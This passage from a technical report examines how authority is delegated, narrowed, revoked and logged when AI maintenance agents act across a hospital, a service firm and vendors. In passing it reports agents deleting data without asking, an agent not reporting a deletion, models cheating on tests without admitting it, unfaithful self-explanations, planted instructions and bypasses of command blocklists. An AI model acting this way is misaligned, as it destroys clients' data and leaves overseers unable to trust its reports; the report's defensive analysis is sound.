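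Either form can show the hospital the whole path, selected parts of it or only the current actor, which makes six combinations. If the agent's requests go out through a gateway that the firm runs, a token showing only the current actor could identify the gateway and hide the vendor. A hospital that wants to exclude certain vendors therefore needs to see more of the path. Prasad and colleagues' example for full disclosure is an emergency change to a live system in critical infrastructure, which is similar to an urgent repair at a hospital.

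| | "act" in RFC 8693 | Delegation chain | Actor chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Current actor, and optionally earlier ones | Both parties to each handover, the time and optionally the limits | Actors in order, as far as the chosen profile discloses them |
| Who vouches for a step | The issuer | The issuer, and preferably the delegating agent | The issuer, joined in the verified form by each actor |
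| Use of earlier steps in access decisions | None | The hospital's issuer can check them before it issues a token | Allowed, if the token discloses them |
| Branching work | No specific rules | Straight chains only | No rules for merging branches |
| Standing | Published standard | Individual proposal | Individual proposal |

The delegation chain suits a hospital that wants to know at which step a permission became broader, while the actor chain suits a firm that has to prove the path of delegation without revealing every supplier on it. An optional part of the actor-chain proposal lets a recipient sign that it accepted responsibility for a step, which could help in a later dispute between a firm and its vendor over who had taken on a job.

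Neither proposal has the standing of the cross-domain method. Anyone can submit such a draft to the IETF, and each version lapses after six months. The June 2026 versions of these two expire on 8 and 17 December. A third draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), proposes a common way to describe actors in several types of token and to classify what kind of entity each actor is. A vendor that builds for one of these drafts now may have to rebuild if the IETF adopts another.

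All of these methods follow tokens, so a company that never requests or exchanges one may not appear in the chain. The model developer is usually such a company, so even a complete chain could omit the organization whose model produced the decision to delete the hospital's volume.

### When nobody is signed in

The disk-space alert in the original hospital example came at night, when no administrator had asked for anything. RFC 8693 requires a subject token for every exchange, and in the usual OAuth procedure the subject is a person who has just approved the request. At night, the agent's authority comes instead from a maintenance contract that the hospital's managers may have signed two years earlier.

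The firm could keep a credential from the administrator's last session. RFC 8693 lets an issuer provide a refresh token for work that continues after the user has logged off. But the token used that night would then show the agent deleting the volume on her behalf, although she was asleep and had approved a different job. The arrangement would also probably fail when she left her job and the hospital closed her account.

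Alternatively, the agent could use an application identity and act in its own name. The log would correctly show that the agent acted, but the token would not show whose authority it acted on. Jones and colleagues note that a party acting on its own behalf is neither delegating nor impersonating. An investigator would have to infer the hospital's consent from the account's settings and the contract.

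Making the maintenance agreement the token's subject would fit better. The hospital would create an account for the agreement, and the night's token would name that account instead of the administrator named in the afternoon's token. RFC 8693 defines the subject as a party, which need not be a person. Schwenkschuster and colleagues describe a software build system that uses another company's servers, with tokens that carry details of the build instead of a user's name. A maintenance token could similarly carry the number of the alert that started the work.

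Someone has to translate the contract into permissions for the agent. A contract may require the firm to "maintain the storage systems", while the agent's token needs a list of specific permissions, such as "read volumes, delete snapshots". Whoever writes the list decides how much of the contract the agent can carry out. If that person adds permission to delete live volumes to save time later, the token will be valid even if the contract never allowed those deletions.

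Liu and colleagues begin every delegation chain with a human's approval. The issuer can then skip asking the user about a handover, including one at night, if a standing authorization or a pre-approved policy covers it. The reference to the original approval can point to any stable record, so a hospital could use a signed schedule attached to its maintenance contract.

If nothing already authorizes the handover, the issuer can require the user's approval, and the agent sends the user a link. At two in the morning, the alert might have to wait until she responds. The firm's technician on duty could approve the request instead, but the technician's approval would count as the firm's, not the hospital's, unless the hospital had authorized her to give it.

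Calling the administrator each time would create another problem. NIST warns that people who receive too many approval requests begin to accept them by reflex. Attackers exploit this habit by flooding a user with sign-in prompts until she accepts one. NIST mentions an alternative in which a person approves a plan of action in advance. The hospital could approve a plan during the day listing the folders an agent may clear, and the agent would need to wake someone only for a step outside it.

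### NIST's project on agent identity

In February 2026 Booth and colleagues asked industry about many of these problems. Their questions included how to handle authority when an agent acts on someone's behalf, how an agent can prove that it is allowed to take a specific action, and how to limit its permissions when nobody can predict what it will need to do. They proposed starting from existing standards, including OAuth.

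The paper's possible demonstrations involve agents that help office staff, handle security information, or develop and deploy software. NIST prioritized these over external agents from untrusted sources because an enterprise has more control over its own agents and can see more of what they do. A contractor could supply a security agent, but the paper gives no example of authority passing from a client through a service firm to a vendor's agent.

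Comments were due within eight weeks. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November conference talk. The NCCoE has since released a summary of the comments and now reviews feedback on a rolling basis.

In its August post, NIST criticized current habits, such as sharing passwords with agents, and promised a second post on principles for lasting designs. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) followed on 27 October. NIST intends the project to produce a practice guide based on commercially available technology. The guide could show a hospital how to configure its issuer, but would not require a service firm or vendor to support the same features.

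### Whether existing standards are enough

NIST expects secure agent systems to develop from today's identity standards. It attributes many current risks to people repeating old mistakes by sharing credentials with agents, giving them keys that last too long, or granting them more access than they need. The losses of 2025 and 2026 partly support this view, since Drift's tokens stayed valid too long and PocketOS's gave too much access. Existing standards already allow for shorter-lived tokens with narrower access.

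The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a sign-in standard built on OAuth, was more cautious in its answer to a separate NIST request. It said that agents need fine-grained results from an identity layer that is still maturing, and that people expect more from this layer than organizations have put in place. This is partly a complaint about adoption, since a specification for narrow permissions does not help a hospital whose storage server offers only "read" and "administrator" access.

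Some companies that responded to the concept paper want to extend or test the existing standards. Pindrop, which sells tools for detecting faked voices, asked NIST to treat each human authorization as a separate record and to address whether a real person gave it. The proposal would favor Pindrop's products, but the risk does apply to maintenance. If a firm telephones an administrator at night for approval, an impostor with a synthetic voice might answer or call back.

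SpruceID, which sells digital credential software, asked for a demonstration comparing OAuth delegation with credentials that contain the permission themselves. With such credentials, the hospital could give the firm a signed document allowing it to delete snapshots, and the firm could pass a narrower version to the agent. The storage server would check the documents without needing a new token from an issuer at every step. SpruceID wanted the test to compare scalability, security and running costs, because the better choice may depend on the deployment.

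A reader from the company Hushmesh went further in a comment below NIST's August post, arguing that an agent inherits the weaknesses of the organization that runs it, including those of its staff, keys and servers. The reader argued that when agents work across several companies, everyone who relies on them depends on all of those companies, and concluded that this calls for a new architecture. If a hospital's maintenance relied on three issuers, each with an independent 1% chance of compromise in a year, the chance of at least one compromise would be about 3%. A new architecture might make such dependencies easier to check but wouldn't remove them.

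When a hospital uses one service firm, existing standards can identify the agent and the party it acts for, and the approved cross-domain method can carry that information between the two. The case for new standards is stronger when the firm relies on a vendor or subcontractor, because the hospital may need to verify handovers of authority that took place outside both its own systems and the firm's.

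Another reader objected that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access. Neither the delegation chain nor the actor chain solves this problem. If the night agent had valid permission to delete volumes, the storage server would still delete the patient records even if every signature in the agent's chain were correct.

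## How an agent's authority is narrowed, checked and withdrawn

The hospital can best protect against losing a live volume by keeping permission to delete volumes out of the agent's token. The hospital and the service firm can also check each request before it reaches the storage server and withdraw the agent's access when something goes wrong.

### What remains after several grants

Two short formulas express the rule of attenuation. If authority passes through *n* grants, and Gᵢ is the set of actions that grant *i* allows, the agent at the end may do only what every grant allows. Its authority also ends when the earliest grant expires:

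```
Aₙ = G₁ ∩ G₂ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ
Tₙ = min(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)
```

For a disk-space alert at the hospital, the grants might look like this:

| Grant | Actions allowed | Expires |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital to service firm | Read disk usage, delete temporary files, delete snapshots | 06:00 |
| Service firm to agent | Read disk usage, delete temporary files, delete volumes | 02:30 |
| Agent to a clean-up sub-agent | Read disk usage, delete temporary files | 03:00 |
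| What the sub-agent may do | Read disk usage, delete temporary files | 02:30 |

The firm's grant to its agent wrongly includes permission to delete volumes, but the mistake has no effect because the hospital never gave the firm that permission. If it had, the agent could have deleted the patient records, even though its sub-agent could not.

The calculation protects the hospital only if the credential matches what the hospital meant to allow. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to one person. The system turns this permission into a credential for sending mail, and the mail service, though it checks the credential correctly, would deliver any message to anyone. At the hospital, permission to "delete temporary files" might similarly become permission to "write to storage". Under Zhou and Zhang's test,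 the approved policy must allow every effect that the credentials and checks allow. To apply the test, the hospital would have to list everything the firm's credential permits, including things the agent has never tried.

Listing what an agent may do is safer than listing what it may not, because an agent that cannot use one delete command may find another. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a tool called ShellSieve that used a language model to look for ways around 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists had gaps, depending on the type of bypass.

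### Narrowing a token without asking the issuer

Under token exchange, an agent has to ask an issuer for each narrower token. The holder of a macaroon, a type of token that Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced in 2014, can narrow it without asking the issuer. Macaroons rely on a keyed hash (HMAC), which turns a secret key and some text into a short code. Anyone with the key can recompute the code, but it is infeasible to work out the key from the code.

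The hospital's storage server starts with a secret key *k* and an identifier for the token. Each holder can then add a restriction *cᵢ*, using the previous code as the key for the next one:

```
s₀ = HMAC(k, id)
sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)
```

The token contains the identifier, the restrictions in order and only the latest code. Suppose the firm adds "temporary files only" and the agent adds "until 02:30" before handing the token to a sub-agent. The server repeats the calculation from *k*, compares the result with the code in the token and enforces both restrictions. To remove the time limit, the sub-agent would need the previous code, which it never received.

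Only a system that knows *k* can check a macaroon, so the hospital cannot let another company verify its tokens without sharing the key. The agent may also keep the broader token it had before adding the time limit. Nobody can widen the token later, but somebody still has to choose the right restrictions. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called CAPMAS that combines macaroons with choosing permissions by the meaning of the task, but if the choice is wrong, the cryptography still enforces the wrong limits.

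### Keeping the secret away from the agent

A credential broker is a program that holds a secret, such as the hospital's storage key, and uses it for the agent. The agent sends the broker a request, and the broker checks it, signs in to the storage system and returns the result. The agent never receives the key, so an attacker who plants an instruction cannot make the agent reveal it.

Brokers differ in how closely they examine a request. According to Zhou and Zhang, MiniScope relays an agent's requests during a session and ends the session if the user withdraws the authorization for it. SUDP is stricter. The user approves a standard description of one operation, and the broker carries out only an operation that matches it. Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol puts a similar limit in the credential itself, which covers only specific tool calls.

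Payments need the same precision. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe a design by their company, ChainIT, in which an agent can propose a payment but never holds the account credentials. A separate control system issues a credential that works once, for one exact transaction. A hospital could handle deleting a volume the same way.

A broker also concentrates risk. If the service firm runs one broker for 25 clients, an intruder who controls it may reach all 25, much as the Kaseya attackers reached clients through a firm's console. Running the broker at the hospital would limit the damage to the hospital, but someone there would have to keep it running at night. In either place, the broker can become a confused deputy, because an agent following a planted instruction can still request a permitted action.

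### Limits on totals and combinations

Narrow grants can add up to more than anyone intended. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user wants to buy one item, and her agent permits two purchasing agents to buy one each. Both obey their limits, and she ends up with two items. Likewise, if the hospital allows 100 gigabytes of deletions a night and two agents each have a token for 100, they can delete 200. To prevent this, the agents need a shared allowance, and the system must check the allowance and reserve part of it in a single step so that two agents cannot claim the same part.

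Retries make the counting harder because when a deletion request times out, the agent does not know whether the server carried it out. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, treat the allowance as credits that only one agent can hold at a time, and an agent must reserve credit before it acts. They tested the design with software that explores possible orders of events, and with two database processes they deliberately crashed. The total stayed within budget in every case they evaluated, including retries and lost connections. Their tests also caught a deliberately faulty version that refunded credit after a timeout.

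*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) sets budgets for a whole session, including caps on irreversible actions and on total potential damage. A gateway outside the model tracks usage, and each sub-agent starts with its parent's usage already counted. The gateway also blocks dangerous combinations of actions. For instance, a maintenance agent might be allowed to read logs containing patients' names and to post on an outside support site, but not to do both in one session.

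Muruaga evaluated the system on 3,154 synthetic cases. It blocked all 544 data theft attempts in one public benchmark, but 39.9% of them succeeded when Muruaga removed a single pair from the list of forbidden combinations. Another test simulated an attacker with full control of the model by inserting the attacker's command directly. In that test, the system reduced the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%.

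The protection lowered agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve risky steps, and by 13.9 points when the gateway refused those steps outright. The system assumes that the gateway is secure, that the list of forbidden combinations is complete and that the gateway evaluates actions one at a time. It did not stop an attacker who split a theft across two sessions.

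### Withdrawing access from a working agent

Many systems check a token's signature and expiry time themselves, without asking the issuer whether the token is still valid. Packt's *Managing tokens*, a chapter on the identity server Keycloak, warns that applications may then accept a token after the session it was issued for has ended. If the hospital withdraws the agent's permission just after the agent receives a one-hour token, an agent that makes one change every two seconds can make 1,800 more changes before the token expires.

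*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) gives the general formula, which multiplies the rate of changes by the sum of the token's lifetime and the delay before the withdrawal takes effect. If the issuer learned of the withdrawal ten minutes late and renewed the token in the meantime, the agent could make up to 300 more changes.

The hospital can shorten this period by using shorter-lived tokens, live checks with the issuer, or pushed revocation, in which the issuer notifies the storage server of a withdrawal. The table assumes one change every two seconds.

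| Method | Most changes after withdrawal | Requests to the issuer per hour | If the issuer or the connection fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour token, no further check | 1,800 | 1 | Work continues until the token expires |
| Five-minute token | 150 | 12 | Work stops within five minutes |
| Live check before every change | The change already under way | 1,800 | Work stops at once |
| One-hour token with a notice that takes five seconds | 3 | 1 | Work continues, but a lost notice allows up to 1,800 changes |

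IDPro, an association of identity specialists, considers real-time revocation ideal and a well-chosen token lifetime the fallback. The IETF's *Txn-Tokens* (2024), a draft on passing requests between services, gives five minutes as an example lifetime. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends seconds to minutes for delegated tokens.

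An issuer that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. With live checks, the agent can't work during those minutes, whereas with one-hour tokens a short outage might not interrupt it. The hospital could set its server to accept changes when a check can't be completed, but then an attacker could get around a withdrawal by blocking the check. The Coalition for Secure AI says gateways for highly capable agents must refuse requests they cannot check, and need a safe fallback such as handing the work to a person.

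The hospital can use different methods for different actions. In ChainIT's design, a low-risk payment can rely on a recently saved status, while a high-risk one may need a live check. Similarly, a hospital could let the agent read disk usage with a one-hour token but require a live check for every deletion. A short outage would then delay deletions, but monitoring would usually continue.

Live checks can test for more than a cancelled token. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) object that a token's contents stay fixed after it is issued. Their system, built at Huawei on the open-source program OpenFGA, stores each delegation as a link between a user, an agent and a resource. The link can carry a condition, such as "valid only on secure hardware", which the system checks at every request. Ibrahim and Li support the design with formal proofs and with speed tests on large synthetic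 permission models. The design depends on every system consulting a shared record of links before acting, and a hospital and its contractor may be reluctant to share one.

Pushed revocation needs a way to reach every system that accepts the token. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a standard request that a security tool could send to an issuer to cancel all of a user's tokens. The February version of the draft lapsed in August. Even with such a standard, the issuer would have to notify a storage server that checks tokens without contacting the issuer. The draft also covers users' tokens, and an agent that works at night may not be acting for a user.

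Some access should end without anyone having to withdraw it. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a system that cancels a permission as soon as the agent finishes the part of its task that needs it. The clean-up sub-agent would lose its access once it had freed enough space, even if its token was valid for another 20 minutes.

No method of withdrawal can undo everything already in progress. Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking an agent's credential does not cancel a request it has already submitted. If a deletion request times out and the hospital then revokes the agent's access, the agent cannot try again, but the server may still have deleted the volume, so the hospital has to check. Revocation also can't recall data the agent has already sent elsewhere.

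If a signing key is stolen, every system that trusts it has to stop accepting it, because the thief can make new tokens as fast as the hospital cancels old ones. Pogorelec (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery*, describes an attack in which foreign intruders used such a key to steal more than 60,000 emails from one US agency.

### Cutting one link when chains meet

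The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that revoking a delegation also cancel everything delegated further down the chain. This suits a single chain, but it can disable too much when two chains share an agent. Suppose the firm's storage agent and the hospital's own scheduling system both authorize an agent that checks backups. If the hospital cuts off the storage agent, the backup checker should still be able to work for the scheduling system.

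VERA, the prototype by Liu and colleagues, cancels only the agents that have lost every path back to an original source of authority. If *G* is the graph of all delegations and *e* is the one that someone withdraws, those agents are:

```
reach(G) \ reach(G without e)
```

Here "reach" means all the agents that an unbroken path connects to such a source, and the backslash means "except".

The prototype replayed 1,960 withdrawals from workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for AI agents. VERA scored perfectly because its own rule defines the correct answer, so the results for simpler methods are more useful. A full cascade matched VERA's answer in only 35.7% of cases. A cascade limited to one company's agents matched it in 49.0%, but failed in all 880 cases where an agent at another company should have lost access. For the hospital, this failure is more dangerous than the full cascade's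 errors, because the firm might shut down its own agent while the vendor's sub-agent kept running.

A system that withdraws several delegations at once must calculate their combined effect. The backup checker should stop only when it loses both of its links, so a system that evaluates each loss separately would leave it running. In tests on random graphs, separate calculations missed at least one agent about 21% of the time.

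In VERA, one surviving path is enough, which would be wrong if the hospital required two parties to agree. VERA also relies on the companies to sign honest records, and it does not deliver the withdrawal notices itself. The LangGraph evidence comes from only 25 combinations of workflow and input, each repeated 20 times, so it does not show how often chains meet in real maintenance.

### Asking a person first

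Some maintenance requires dangerous steps, and the hospital may want a person to approve each one. The storage system or a gateway has to enforce that rule, because a model can fail to follow an instruction to ask first, as PocketOS's agent did.

Muruaga's gateway scores each action on how irreversible it is, how much damage it could do and how sensitive the data are. An action above a set score needs an approval token that works once, for that exact action and target. If a technician approves the deletion of volume 17, the agent cannot use that approval to delete volume 18. Attempts to reuse or alter approvals failed in the tests, though Muruaga designed both the attacks and the defence.

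The scores depend on labels that people assign in advance. If the hospital's inventory lists the patient records as a spare copy, deleting them may not require approval. Even if it does, a technician will probably approve a request that says only "delete leftover copy". She is more likely to notice the mistake if the request also shows when someone last wrote to the volume and whether a backup exists.

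People can start approving changes by reflex, a problem called approval fatigue, even when only a small share of changes needs approval. An agent that makes one change every two seconds and needs approval for 1% of them would interrupt someone 18 times an hour. Rashidi cites a review of 290 public misuse reports, which found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to files and constantly approving its actions. That choice may explain why people turn approval off, but the reports do not measure how often a tired approver lets a harmful step through.

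Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping related operations under one approval and reusing it while its conditions hold. The technician can then give each request more attention, but a mistaken approval covers more changes. The misuse review proposes staging an agent's changes so that a person can inspect the result and restore an earlier version. The technician might then review one list of 200 deletions in the morning instead of answering 200 requests overnight.

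### When a permitted action is the wrong one

None of these methods determines which permitted action is right, a limit Muruaga acknowledges. In the tests, 60.4% of the 510 attacks meant to cause direct harm still succeeded, because they needed only a single action that the agent had permission to take.

An agent can make the same kind of mistake without an attacker. Rashidi cites a study in which agents took well-meant steps outside their task at rates of up to 17.1%. Rashidi also found that none of the access-control research in a survey of 39 papers addressed the problem. Narrower permissions would block some of those steps, but not the ones that need the same permission as the right action.

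Suppose the hospital's radiology program saves each scan in a temporary folder before filing it. The night agent, which has permission to delete temporary files, deletes a scan before the program files it. Every grant in the chain allowed the deletion, and a live check would have confirmed that the agent's access was current. The hospital could add a rule that protects files less than a day old, but the agent would still delete a scan stuck in the folder for a week.

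## What must be logged to show who did what

When a permitted deletion turns out to be wrong, as with the radiology scan, the hospital has to find out what happened and who allowed it. Several companies hold the records it needs. According to Infosys, one agent task may involve 20 tool calls across six systems.

### What each party can record

Return to the deleted volume of patient records, and call it volume 17. If every party kept the records it could, they would look roughly like this:

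| Party | Records it can keep | What they show about the deletion | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Sign-ins, changes to permissions, and the storage commands that its cloud host logs | The firm's account deleted volume 17 at 02:14 | The agent's instructions, and any approval at the firm |
| Service firm | Alerts, tickets, approvals and the credentials it issued | A disk-space alert started an unattended job | What the agent read before it acted |
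| Agent vendor | Standing instructions, the text the agent read, its tool calls and their results | The agent took the volume for a leftover copy and called a delete tool | Whether the hospital had agreed to such deletions |
| Model developer | Requests, replies, the model version and the vendor's account | The model's reply asked for the deletion | Which client it concerned, and whether the command ran |

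No row shows who authorized the deletion. The hospital's permission settings made it technically possible, the firm assigned the job, and the maintenance contract may or may not have covered live volumes. An investigator needs the permission settings, the job assignment, and the contract, which is not a log.

### The night under a shared account

Many organizations do not give agents their own accounts. *AI Identity* cites figures showing that 45.6% of organizations run agents on shared keys and only 21.9% treat agents as separate identities.

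Suppose the firm's storage agent, its backup agent and the technician on duty all use one account at the hospital, "svc-maint", and connect through the same gateway. An investigator who persuaded every party to cooperate might collect these lines from the night of 3 December:

```
hospital sign-in  02:11:52  user=svc-maint  from=198.51.100.20
hospital storage  02:14:09  user=svc-maint  DeleteVolume volume=17
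firm tickets      02:11     ticket=48213  alert="disk 91% full"
firm tickets      02:15     ticket=48213  closed  "space freed"
vendor sessions   02:13:31  session=a91f  tool=delete_volume
vendor sessions   02:13:48  session=c207  tool=delete_volume
model requests    02:13:30  request=7q2  account=vendor
```

The hospital's two log lines could have come from the storage agent, the technician, or a thief with the account's key. The ticket suggests that the agent was at work. Two of the vendor's sessions called a delete tool at about the right time, and one of them may have been working for a school.

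The investigator cannot reliably match an agent's changes to the hospital's log by time, because the companies' clocks may disagree. If the clocks differ by up to 30 seconds in either direction and an agent makes a change every two seconds, about 30 of its changes could match any one line in the log. The investigator can say that the storage agent probably deleted the volume, but has no evidence of who gave the account permission to do so.

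### The same night with a task identifier

Infosys recommends creating a unique identifier when a task begins and putting it in every credential, tool call and sub-agent token for that task. Each record should also name the agent, its registered purpose and the chain of authority behind it. With those fields, and an account for the maintenance agreement as the token's subject, the night looks different:

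```
hospital policy   14 Nov 10:02  user=it-manager
                  firm-access add=volumes:delete
                  reason="fewer night calls"
firm tickets      02:11:50  task=7f3c  chain=agreement-14>firm
                  ticket=48213  approval=not-required
hospital issuer   02:11:52  task=7f3c  chain=agreement-14>firm>agent
                  scope=volumes:delete
model requests    02:14:07  task=7f3c  chain=agreement-14>firm>agent
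                  request=7q2  model=m-11
vendor sessions   02:14:08  task=7f3c  chain=agreement-14>firm>agent
                  prompt=v118  tool=delete_volume  volume=17
hospital storage  02:14:09  task=7f3c  chain=agreement-14>firm>agent
                  DeleteVolume volume=17
```

The investigator can now search every log for "7f3c" and ignore the school's session. The lines show that the storage agent deleted the volume while working under the maintenance agreement, and that the firm's rules did not require anyone's approval. They also give the version of the agent's instructions, so the vendor can retrieve the text in force that night.

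The most useful log entry, which has no task identifier, records that the hospital's own IT manager gave the firm permission to delete volumes on 14 November, 19 days before any task used it. The hospital will find this entry only if it still has the log and looks up when the permission was first granted. It therefore makes sense to keep records of permission changes longer than records of routine commands.

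The log lines still don't show whether the IT manager was entitled to make that change, or whether agreement 14 covers live patient records. To find out, a reviewer would need to check the hospital's internal rules and the contract.

If the agent writes the identifier into each request, an agent that mixes up two jobs will also mix up their records. The firm's issuer should instead put the identifier in the signed token, next to the "act" claim, and the hospital's storage server should copy it from there. Many storage systems have no field for the identifier, and with those the firm has to use whatever the cloud host provides.

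### What cloud logs already carry

In Microsoft's cloud, a client's sign-in log shows that a contractor's technician comes from a service provider and records which tenant she belongs to. Programs that sign in by themselves appear in a separate log under their application identities, so the client can tell the contractor's staff from its software unless an agent works inside a technician's session.

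Amazon's cloud has a field called source identity that suits longer chains. Programs there often pass through several roles. The firm's agent might take a role in the firm's own account and use it to take another at the hospital. Each step normally replaces the name that appears in the log with the name of the new role and session. A source identity, once set at the first step, stays with the credentials through every later role, and nobody along the way can change it. The hospital's log of the deletion would include something like this:

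```
"eventName": "DeleteVolume",
"userIdentity": {
  "type": "AssumedRole",
  "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/FirmMaint/night",
  "sessionContext": { "sourceIdentity": "storage-agent.7f3c" }
}
```

The long line shows only the hospital's role and a session name the firm chose. The last line connects the deletion to one agent and one task.

Every role on the path must permit a source identity, or the request for the role fails. A firm that turns the feature on before its clients have updated their roles may not expect these failures. The firm's software chooses the value, and Amazon does not check that it is true. The hospital can only require that it follow an agreed pattern. The field holds at most 64 characters, which is enough for an agent's name and a task number but not a full delegation chain. It also does not follow the work outside Amazon's cloud.

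Amazon's log records the deletion of a volume by default, but it records the reading of individual files in Amazon's main file storage service only if the customer turns on that logging and pays for it. A hospital that relied on the default settings could show that an agent deleted a volume, but not which stored patient files the agent had opened beforehand.

For the agent's own steps, Infosys describes OpenTelemetry as the dominant framework for attaching identity and task information to records. OpenTelemetry is an open-source standard for tracing work through software. All the steps of a job share a trace number, and each step, called a span, names the step that started it. Its conventions for AI give common names to an agent's run, a request to a model and the use of a tool:

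```
trace=5b8e  span=1           invoke_agent  agent=storage-agent
trace=5b8e  span=2 parent=1  chat          model=m-11
trace=5b8e  span=3 parent=1  execute_tool  tool=delete_volume
```

Shared names would let the hospital read traces from different vendors without learning a new format for each. The conventions were still experimental in 2025, and vendors that adopted them early may have to change their field names.

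Tracing is weaker as evidence because engineers built it to find faults. To protect privacy, the conventions leave out prompts and tool arguments unless someone turns them on, so the trace above would show that the agent called a delete tool but not that it chose volume 17. Companies that handle many requests often keep only a sample of their traces. If the vendor kept one in ten, the trace for this deletion would probably be gone. The trace number also travels in an unsigned header, and a company receiving a request from outside may discard it and start a new trace. A task identifier in a signed token is more likely to be kept when a request passes between companies.

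### Making changes to a log visible

The firm and the vendor both have reasons to want a record to look better after an accident. A hash chain makes later editing detectable. It uses fingerprints like those in software signatures, computed here by a hash function, H. Each entry's fingerprint covers the entry *eᵢ* and the previous fingerprint:

```
hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)
```

If the vendor changes entry 3 in a log of five, that entry's fingerprint no longer matches. The fingerprints of entries 4 and 5 don't match either, because each depends on the one before it. Removing entry 3 also breaks the chain.

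This calculation needs no secret key, unlike the codes in a macaroon, so anyone can check the chain. But whoever controls the log can also rewrite entry 3 and recalculate every fingerprint after it. To make such a change detectable, the vendor can deposit the latest fingerprint with someone outside its control, such as the hospital or a timestamping service. A rewritten log would no longer produce the deposited value. Amazon's logging service offers customers a version of this. Every hour, it produces a signed file with the fingerprints of the latest log files and a link to the previous hour's file.

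The longer the interval between deposits, the longer the vendor has to alter the log. If it deposits a fingerprint every hour on the hour, it can rewrite its record of what happened at 02:14 until 03:00. It could also keep two chains and show one to the firm and the other to the hospital, unless the two clients compare the deposits they received or the vendor uses one depositary for both.

The depositary sees only fingerprints, which limits the exposure of patient data but does not remove it. Someone who holds the fingerprint of a short entry, such as a patient number, can try every possible number until one matches, so the vendor should add random text to each entry before hashing it. If the vendor also builds the chain from fingerprints of the entries instead of the entries themselves, it can erase a patient's details when the law requires it, and the rest of the chain can still be verified.

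A hash chain cannot show that the original record was true. If the agent recorded "deleted leftover copy" when it deleted the patient records, the entry would still be valid and its fingerprint correct. The chain also cannot reveal an action missing from the log, but comparing the two companies' logs can help reveal one. If the hospital's storage log has 41 commands under task 7f3c and the vendor's log has 40 tool calls, either one call is missing from the vendor's log or someone else used the agent's credentials.

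### What an agent's explanation is worth

The vendor's log may also contain the agent's stated reasons, either in text the model wrote while working or in its answer to a later question. After the PocketOS deletion, one headline reported that the agent had admitted to violating its guardrails. The model composes an admission like that afterwards from the text in its context, and it may have no access to what produced the command. The admission is still tempting to use as evidence, because it is in plain English and appears to come from whatever did the damage.

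Two 2025 papers from the AI company Anthropic show that models' accounts of their own reasoning can be incomplete or wrong. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as schools teach it.

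Newer models have replaced all three, but evidence from 2026 gives little reason to trust agents' accounts more. Most of the models that cheated in the AI Security Institute's tests did not admit it, and Gray Swan's storage agent never reported deleting the file.

An agent's explanation can still be a useful lead. If it wrote "volume 17 is named old-copy, so it is safe to delete", an investigator can check whether the volume had that name. But something the agent left out of its explanation, such as an instruction planted in a ticket, may still have influenced what it did.

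Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) says existing incident frameworks do not adequately handle some features of AI, including that the reasons for its decisions can't be observed. It warns that an organization may end up suspending its whole system if it cannot work out how far a problem extends. A service firm, for example, could have to stop maintenance at every client because of one bad deletion.

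Reruns give better evidence of cause than explanations do. Suppose the vendor gives the same model the same text 100 times, and 60 runs end in a decision to delete volume 17. When the vendor changes the name from "old-copy" to "patient-records" and repeats the test, only two runs do. The name clearly affects the agent's behavior, and the hospital and the vendor both have something to fix. The test estimates how often such runs lead to that decision, but it cannot establish what caused the decision on the night of the deletion. Microsoft similarly cautions that an investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without isolating a single defect.

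A rerun needs the exact instructions, tool results, settings and model version, and it has to use a copy of the storage system so that no real data gets deleted. If the developer has retired the model, the rerun may be impossible.

### Disputes over access and retention

Having its own copy of the task records protects the hospital better than a contract clause saying it owns them, because whoever holds a log can delete it. The hospital can ask the firm to send the records to the hospital's own log store as the work happens, so nobody can withhold them after an accident.

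**Retention.** A complete reconstruction is possible only until the first of the necessary logs expires. If the hospital keeps its logs for a year, the firm for six months, the vendor for 90 days and the developer for 30, the parties have 30 days to notice the problem and save the records. The US federal logging memorandum, M-21-31, binds none of them. Someone will probably notice a deleted volume within hours, but a deleted scan might go unnoticed until the patient's next appointment.

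A full log of an agent's prompts at a hospital creates a second copy of the patient data in them. Microsoft acknowledges that minimal logging and short retention protect privacy but leave investigators with less evidence. Companies have to reconcile privacy with the needs of an investigation before an incident.

Some customers ask the model developer for zero data retention, under which the developer does not store prompts and outputs, apart from exceptions that vary by provider. The developer's row in the table of records may then be almost empty. In a memorandum issued on 3 December 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche told US prosecutors to consider whether a company's records allow a reliable account of the human instructions and of what the AI did, according to Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*. The memorandum mentions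 zero data retention by name, but it creates no new legal duties and requires no particular way of keeping records. A firm can still choose zero data retention, but it should be ready to explain why.

Even if the developer retains nothing, the hospital can keep the evidence. The vendor can encrypt each prompt and send it to the hospital, which already holds the patients' data. The vendor would keep only the fingerprint, which is enough to detect changes to the hospital's copy.

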